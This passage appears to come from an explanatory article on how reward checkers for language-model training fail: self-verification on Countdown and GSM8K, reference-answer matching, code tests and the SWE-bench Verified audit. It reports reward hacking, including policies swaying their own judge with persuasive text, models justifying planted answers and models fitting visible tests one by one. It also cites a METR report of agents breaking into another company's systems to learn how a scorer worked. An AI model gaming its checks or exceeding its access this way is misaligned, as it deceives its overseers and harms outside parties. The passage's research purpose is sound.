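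Self-verification held up on Countdown and failed on GSM8K, possibly because the GSM8K runs were longer. The judge's input may also explain the difference. On Countdown, the verification prompt contained only the expression, the numbers and the target, so the policy had no room for persuasive text. On GSM8K, the judge read the whole argument. Hiding the reasoning from the judge might prevent gaming through persuasive text, but on harder problems the judge would then have to solve the question itself.

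When a model judges its own answers, the check is not fully external. The judge shares the policy's errors, so it will probably make the same mistakes when checking as when solving. The policy can also change the verdict by changing the text of an answer without making it more correct. A separate judge may have different errors, but the policy can still change its verdict in this way.

RLME's accuracy stayed stable when Rentschler and Roberts included the true answer in the judge's prompt for 10% of the questions, and declined only slightly when they did so for 1%. They think the known answers anchor the judge's assessment of correctness.

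The scale of the reward may matter too. RLME subtracts the group's mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Suppose a judge that sees the true answer gives "Yes" a probability of 0.9 for one correct response and 0.001 for five wrong ones. The correct response then has an advantage of about +5.7. In a group where the judge doesn't see the true answer and gives 0.90 to three responses and 0.99 to the others, the advantages are only about ±0.05. If the judge saw the true answer for 1% of the questions, those questions would then supply more than a quarter of the total absolute advantage. If scale is the reason, the same 1% might have much less effect under ordinary GRPO, which brings all groups to a similar scale.

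### How outside checkers fail

The simplest checker compares the model's final answer with a reference answer, and it can reject a correct answer because of its form. For GSM8K, Rentschler and Roberts removed commas, currency symbols and units from the reference answers before matching. A model that writes 1,000 would get no reward for a reference answer of 1000 unless its own answer is cleaned in the same way. Absolute Zero instead compares values in Python, so differences such as the order of a set's elements don't matter. Rejecting answers for their form is a consistent error, but it may do little harm if the model can avoid it by writing 1000. The problem is worse when a correct answer has many equivalent forms, as an algebraic expression does, and the model cannot learn which one the reference answer uses.

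Rewarding a matching answer also doesn't test how the model reached it. In another experiment, Rentschler and Roberts put the true answer in the policy's prompt during training and a random answer in the prompt at test time. The model rewarded for matching the answer key and the model whose judge considered only correctness both learned to justify whatever answer they were given. A model whose judge assessed whether the solution led logically from the question to an answer was right over 80% of the time despite the false hint. In this experiment the judge corrected a weakness of the answer key, although the same kind of judge had failed as the only source of reward.

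Tests for code can be too weak or too strict. Weak tests pass programs that fail on other inputs, and a model that sees the tests can write a separate rule for each one. Absolute Zero's induction tasks hide some input-output pairs from the model to prevent this.

Some tests are too strict in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which a model repairs bugs in real software and tests decide whether it succeeded. According to Epoch AI's 2026 page on the benchmark, OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. The rate is probably lower among the other problems, because OpenAI selected the audited ones for their frequent failures.

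The audit concerns evaluation, but using the same tests as a training reward would penalise some correct repairs. Developers also need to prevent the model from accessing the checker. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents that broke into another company's systems during a test seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the scorer worked.
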